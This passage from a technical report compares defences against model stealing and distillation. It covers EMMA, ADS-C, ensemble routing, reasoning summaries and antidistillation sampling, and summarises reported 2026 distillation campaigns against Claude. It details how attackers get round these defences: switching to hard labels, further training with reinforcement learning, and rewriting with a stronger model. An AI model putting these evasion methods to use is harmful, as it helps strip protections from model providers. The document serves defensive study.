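The rate also depends on how much accuracy the provider gives up and which images the attacker has. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measures both effects with EMMA, a defence that multiplies a single classifier's probabilities by a fixed matrix. Each row of the matrix spreads one class's probability over all the classes. The table gives the exchange rates derived from the paper's CIFAR-10 results, for EMMA and for randomly altering the probabilities.

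| Attacker's images | Defence | 1 point given up | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | EMMA | 23.4 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet, chosen to match the task | Random | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, chosen to match the task | EMMA | 7.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

EMMA gains the most protection from the first point of accuracy it gives up, and less from each further point. The rate of protection gained per point of accuracy lost falls by about two thirds when the attacker has more suitable images. Random alteration meets the threshold rate of 1 in most columns, which suggests that the threshold is low.

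EMMA needs only one model and a matrix multiplication, so it takes much less computation than a soft vote, but it distorts the probabilities that some users rely on. In one test with CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 2.35 points, but the matrix moved an average of 77% of the probability away from the predicted class. A completely certain prediction would therefore typically be reported at about 23%. An attacker might also learn to reverse the matrix, because it is fixed.

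### Keeping every top answer

ADS-C, from July 2026, goes further and guarantees that the top answer never changes. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence designed for text, to a single classifier. The provider trains a small stand-in for the attacker's student and finds the direction in which to shift its weights so that it agrees less with the teacher. The provider then stores two copies of the stand-in, one shifted slightly in that direction and one shifted the opposite way.

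For each query, the provider compares the two copies' probabilities. If the harmful copy gives class $y$ more probability than the other copy, then a student that learns to favour $y$ on this image will tend to get worse. The provider therefore raises the published probability of $y$. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $\Delta_y$ for the difference between the copies' log-probabilities, divided by the distance between their weights, the published answer is

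$$\hat p_y \;\propto\; p_y\, e^{\lambda \Delta_y}$$

This method fails the break-even test when it applies the same alteration strength, $\lambda$, to every image. At $\lambda = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100, the student loses 5.9 points and the service loses 12.2, so the student loses 0.48 points for each point the service loses. On CIFAR-10 the rate is 0.85. The alteration changes the top answer on many images where the teacher's confidence was already low, which reduces accuracy for honest users but hardly affects the student.

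ADS-C fixes this by limiting the strength separately for each image. Let $g_j$ be the teacher's top log-probability minus that of rival class $j$, and let $c_j = \Delta_j - \Delta_{\text{top}}$ be the speed at which the alteration closes this gap. The provider uses the requested strength or the following limit, whichever is smaller:

$$\min_{j:\,c_j>0} \frac{g_j - m}{c_j}$$

The small margin $m$, set to 0.05, keeps the top class ahead. If an image's gap is already smaller than $m$, the provider does not alter the answer. Suppose a two-class teacher answers (0.88, 0.12), a gap of about 2, and the alteration shrinks the gap by 4 per unit of strength. The strength is then limited to (2 − 0.05) / 4, or about 0.49. At that strength the customer sees roughly (0.51, 0.49), with the same class on top.

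At the strongest setting in the main tests, students lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. Without the limit, the same damage to students would have lowered honest users' accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points. Students' agreement with the teacher also fell, from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100 and from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10.

### Who pays for ADS-C

Customers who read only the top answer lose nothing, but those who use the probabilities get heavily distorted ones. On CIFAR-100, the average KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the published ones is 0.8 to 0.9 at the recommended setting. When the teacher is almost certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.85 means the top probability falls from nearly 100% to about 43%.

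The provider also has to run the stand-in two extra times per query. *ADS-C* calls this overhead small, but its stand-in for the CIFAR tasks has 20 layers, while the teachers have 110 for CIFAR-100 and 56 for CIFAR-10. If computation is roughly proportional to depth, the two runs add about 36% for CIFAR-100 and 71% for CIFAR-10. That is much more than EDM's hash adds, though less than two additional full-size models would.

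Attackers who train on hard labels are unaffected. Their students reached 47.01% on CIFAR-100 and 81.55% on CIFAR-10, while students trained on undefended probabilities reached 47.34% and 81.44%. An attacker who switches to hard labels therefore loses about a third of a percentage point on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10. A provider whose customers need only the top class could get the same protection against this attacker just by not publishing probabilities. ADS-C's advantage is that it misleads attackers who don't think to switch to hard labels.

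*ADS-C* also tests how much accuracy honest users would lose if the provider tried to hurt hard-label attackers. If the provider drops the limit for a random 10% of images, some top answers change. Hard-label students then fall to 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 73.1% on CIFAR-10, but honest users lose 6.4 and 7.9 points. For each point honest users lose, the students lose only about 1.35 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.07 on CIFAR-10.

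### Why the figures don't form a ranking

ADS-C's 17.4 and 29.6 points can't be compared directly with the falls under EDM and MISLEADER because the attackers are too different. ADS-C's attacker has 50,000 unlabelled images from the teacher's training set. The attackers in the ensemble tests used unrelated or generated images, and some sent as many as 200 million queries.

How much the attacker's images differ from the customers' also affects what a defence can achieve. A service can give wrong top answers to strange pictures with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. When the attacker's images look like the customers', customers will also get the kinds of wrong answers that mislead the attacker. One would expect the low rates for hurting hard-label attackers under ADS-C in that situation, and neither ensemble has been tested in it.

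The students also differ. ADS-C's student is a small ResNet-20 trained for 50 passes over unaltered images. Without any defence, it reaches only 47.34% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with the teacher's 71.23%. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 81.44% after 50,000 queries, whereas Jagielski and colleagues' attacker reached 87.98% after 250 queries, using the same kind of images and a better training method. A drop in accuracy from such a low starting point may not predict the drop for a stronger attacker.

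Both teams have published their code, so a direct comparison is possible. It would use one teacher and run the same attacks, with the same images and students, against a MISLEADER service, an ADS-C service and an ordinary soft vote.

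## Whether the idea carries over to language models

EDM and MISLEADER protect image classifiers, but the companies that now report large-scale extraction sell language models. Nobody seems to have tested an ensemble or a rotation of language models as a defence against distillation, though a test may exist under another name. The closest evidence comes from defences that change the text a single model returns.

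### The campaigns of 2026

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be strict to stop them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the attackers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

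OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been victims, and according to Lawfare, one attack on Google's Gemini used 100,000 queries. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House blamed mostly China-based actors in an April memo. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and said that billions of tokens (words or parts of words) had been extracted since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

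These accusations come from competitors and a rival government. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that similar allegations against DeepSeek in 2025 drew a rebuttal and later resurfaced.

Anthropic names four kinds of response: detecting suspicious traffic, sharing intelligence with other companies and the authorities, verifying accounts more strictly, and developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. The last category could include serving diverse outputs from several models, but Anthropic doesn't mention this and gives no details. According to ASIS International, the White House memo's plans include sharing information with AI companies and helping them coordinate.

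### What changes when the answer is text

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The attacker usually sees only the tokens drawn, and trains the clone to make them likely. With $q$ for the clone's probabilities and $x_{1:t}$ for the text so far, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

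Each sampled token is in effect a hard label. *ADS-C* points out that the probabilities of the tokens that weren't drawn reach the student only in expectation, over many draws. A soft vote that mainly redistributes probability among unlikely tokens would therefore have almost no visible effect on any one answer.

The second difference is that a question put to a language model can have many good answers. If two members of EDM name different classes for a photograph of a frog, at least one is wrong, whereas two language models can solve the same maths problem in different words and both be right. A student can learn from either solution. The limit on fidelity from the classifier case still holds, but it matters less because a clone that words its answers differently can be just as useful.

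### Averaging the next-word probabilities

The closest counterpart to MISLEADER's soft vote would average the surrogates' probabilities for the next token, draw one token from the average and add it to the text that every surrogate sees at the next step. The surrogates need a common vocabulary so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens. A provider that distils its own surrogates can arrange this, but it still has to run all of them for every token and wait for the slowest.

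Drawing a token from the surrogates' average gives every token exactly the same probability as picking a surrogate at random and drawing from that one, so an attacker who sees only the text cannot tell the two methods apart. A soft vote among image classifiers helps the attacker by revealing the average in a single query, whereas an attacker who sees only sampled text has to estimate it from many draws. The attacker would also need many draws to estimate the probabilities of a single undefended language model, so the ensemble adds no new obstacle. With enough text, the best clone learns the average, which is probably close to the teacher's own probabilities if all the surrogates imitate one teacher.

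Users would mostly get fluent text, since each surrogate continues from the words already chosen. But the weakest surrogate could still ruin many answers. Suppose one of three surrogates gives a 0.3% probability, at every step, to a token that ruins the answer, and the other two give it none. Averaging the three lowers the probability to 0.1% per step, which still gives a 63% chance of drawing at least one such token in a 1,000-token answer. Used alone, the weak surrogate would ruin 95% of answers, and the other two would ruin none. Real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, so the example exaggerates the danger.

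### A different model for each request

A language-model version of EDM would send each request to one of several distilled models, which would write the whole answer. This takes no more compute per request than running a single model of the same size. The provider would probably use the same model throughout a conversation, since a change of style or opinion halfway through would confuse the customer.

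A clone of this service learns a mixture of complete answers. If the provider uses all $N$ members equally often, the best prediction of the next token is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p_i(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i(x_{1:t})}{\sum_{j} p_j(x_{1:t})}$$

Here $p_i(x_{1:t})$ is the probability that member $i$ would have written the answer so far. Suppose the first of two members is nine times as likely as the second to open with a certain sentence. After that sentence, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the clone should mostly continue as the first member would. A text clone can therefore learn several ways of answering and keep them separate. An image clone has no partial answer from which to infer which member is responding, which is why it averages conflicting answers in EDM.

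There is one good argument that variety might still hurt the student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites work by Lippmann and Yang, who found that students gain a lot from imitating a teacher's style of reasoning. Training on answers with a uniform structure even helped more than training on complex reasoning from a stronger model. If consistency matters that much, rotating models with different styles could slow a student down.

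Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested something close to this with a single teacher, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. When a detector flags a customer as an attacker, the provider adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes its writing towards one of four styles:

- informal notes;
- a digression into an unrelated subject before the solution;
- a wrong attempt followed by a correction;
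- dense technical jargon.

A keyed random number determines the style for each request, so the same question can get a different style next time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an equal mix of the four styles lowered the accuracy of three students by about 9 to 11%. The strongest student's accuracy fell by only 6 to 7%.

The digression alone reduced the performance of one of those three students by 32%. The mix was much less harmful than its worst ingredient, but it should have been at least as harmful if variety itself did the damage. The researchers also tried steering only some of the training answers. Students did about as well with half the answers steered as with none, and the effect became pronounced only at three quarters. Students seem to perform well as long as a good share of the answers is easy to learn from.

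An attacker can also rewrite the text to remove the effect. Light paraphrasing didn't work, but rewriting by a stronger language model did. Such a model could presumably also reduce the differences in style between several surrogates.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found students similarly tolerant of wrong answers. It tested defences that change a model's answers after the model has written them, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and 10,000 training prompts. The table gives percentage scores on competition maths problems and programming tasks for the strongest version of each defence. The users' scores are calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

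| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Users, maths | Users, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Free paraphrase by a second model | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |

The second row resembles a service that routes 30% of its requests to a model meant to answer them wrongly. Users lose 18 points in maths, while the student loses about one. A provider that routes requests among good surrogates would send far fewer wrong answers and should expect even less protection.

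Jiang's comparison doesn't include the student's scores before training. The student was already a capable model, so its high scores after training don't show how much it learned from the teacher, and no defence can remove what it already knew. The teacher and student also come from the same model family, which may make copying easier.

Routing could also protect a provider more crudely, by giving attackers weaker models to copy. Anthropic reports that the three campaigns targeted the abilities that most distinguish Claude from its competitors, such as coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. Smaller surrogates may be worse at these abilities, and their clones would then be worse too, but so would the service for the customers who pay most for those abilities.

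When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that attackers may be willing to collect text from more than one teacher, though Anthropic doesn't report how MiniMax used the data.

### A summary by another model

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these traces are valuable training material. Javaheri and colleagues report that the GPT, Claude and Gemini services already return the full final answer but only a summary of the trace. If a second model writes the summary, it acts much like a surrogate, because the attacker sees its summary instead of the teacher's trace.

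A clone trained on this material learns the main steps and the final answers, but little of how the teacher searched for them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives some evidence that the search matters. It found that tampering with the sentences where a model backtracks harmed student models much more than tampering with random sentences. A short summary is likely to leave out many of these backtracking sentences.

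In Jiang's test, removing all the reasoning was the only defence that hurt the student much, and only in maths. Even this result is doubtful, because the maths score for the responses users received fell to 12.6%. Deleting the working can't make a right answer wrong, so either the filter often deleted the answer too or the scoring missed it. If the filter deleted answers, the student trained on damaged data, and the fall in its maths score to 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning.

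Summarising the model's steps leaves an attacker more to use than removing them does. Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries give little protection if the attacker then trains the clone with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Honest users also can't check the original steps, so they have to trust that the summary is accurate.

An ordinary paraphrase gave no protection in Jiang's test and broke some of the users' code. But *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that student models trained on rewrites designed to harm them scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, which is close to guessing. The harm comes from optimising the text against a student, so a second model that merely writes differently doesn't cause it.

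### Antidistillation sampling

The main tested alternative keeps the teacher but changes which tokens it samples. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) favours tokens that are plausible under the teacher's distribution but would make a student trained on them perform worse.

As in ADS-C, the version for classifiers, the provider uses a small stand-in for the attacker's student. Let $\theta$ be the stand-in's weights and $\ell$ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect. Training on a token $x$ moves the weights by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes $x$ more likely. To first order, this changes the loss by

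$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\; \nabla \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta)\big\rangle$$

If the inner product is positive, training on the token makes the stand-in worse. Calculating it directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every step. But it also measures how quickly $\log p(x)$ changes as the weights move in the direction $\nabla\ell$, so comparing two copies of the stand-in, one with its weights shifted slightly in that direction, is enough to score every token.

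The full procedure is:

1. Before serving anyone, the provider calculates the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ and stores a second copy of the stand-in with weights $\theta + \varepsilon g$, where $\varepsilon$ is very small.
2. For each new token, it runs the teacher and both copies on the text so far.
3. It calculates a score for every possible token:

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta+\varepsilon g) - \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

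4. It draws the next token with probability proportional to $p_T(x)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \hat\Delta(x)}$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\tau$ the sampling temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60% and "then" 40%, the temperature is 1, and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "then". The probabilities become about 36% and 64%. Either word would suit the reader, but the provider is now more likely to return "then", the word that a worse student would tend to produce.

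Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student, so they tested the defence on a student it wasn't designed against. They compared it with raising the sampling temperature, which also makes text worse for training. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still reached 70%.

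That is a large improvement over random noise, but the text can become much worse. In a published example at 82.0% teacher accuracy, the reasoning reads almost normally until some stray words near the end. In one at 70.8%, the reasoning opens with unrelated words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* has an example that repeats one character over and over.

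Much of this damage does not show up in teacher accuracy. The usual test prompts the model for a final answer after the reasoning, so a trace that ends in nonsense can still count as correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues for also judging the fluency and usability of the traces.

When Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried the method on their Gemma teacher, 10.4% of the traces got stuck in repetition and 19.5% had no final answer. Generation slowed from 21.5 to 14.6 tokens per second, and the answers were twice as long on average. This re-test may be unfair, however. The formula adds the stand-in's score for each token to the teacher's, so the two models need a common vocabulary, but their Qwen stand-in has a different vocabulary from Gemma's. An imperfect match between the vocabularies could garble the text by itself.

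They also tried *DOGe* (2025), which retrains the teacher's last layer to mislead students and so needs no extra model when it answers. In their tests, its answers averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 for the unaltered teacher, partly because *DOGe* also often got stuck. After they removed the broken traces, all three defences harmed students about equally.

How well antidistillation sampling works also depends on the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that whether a defence is judged to work can change with the number of queries, the number of different prompts and the features of the interface. Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker trains the student further with reinforcement learning after distillation. They used three strengths of the defence, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original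 value. All three harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered text. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and a teacher that has lost 86% of its accuracy is of no use to customers. The student had half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that a rival company would train.
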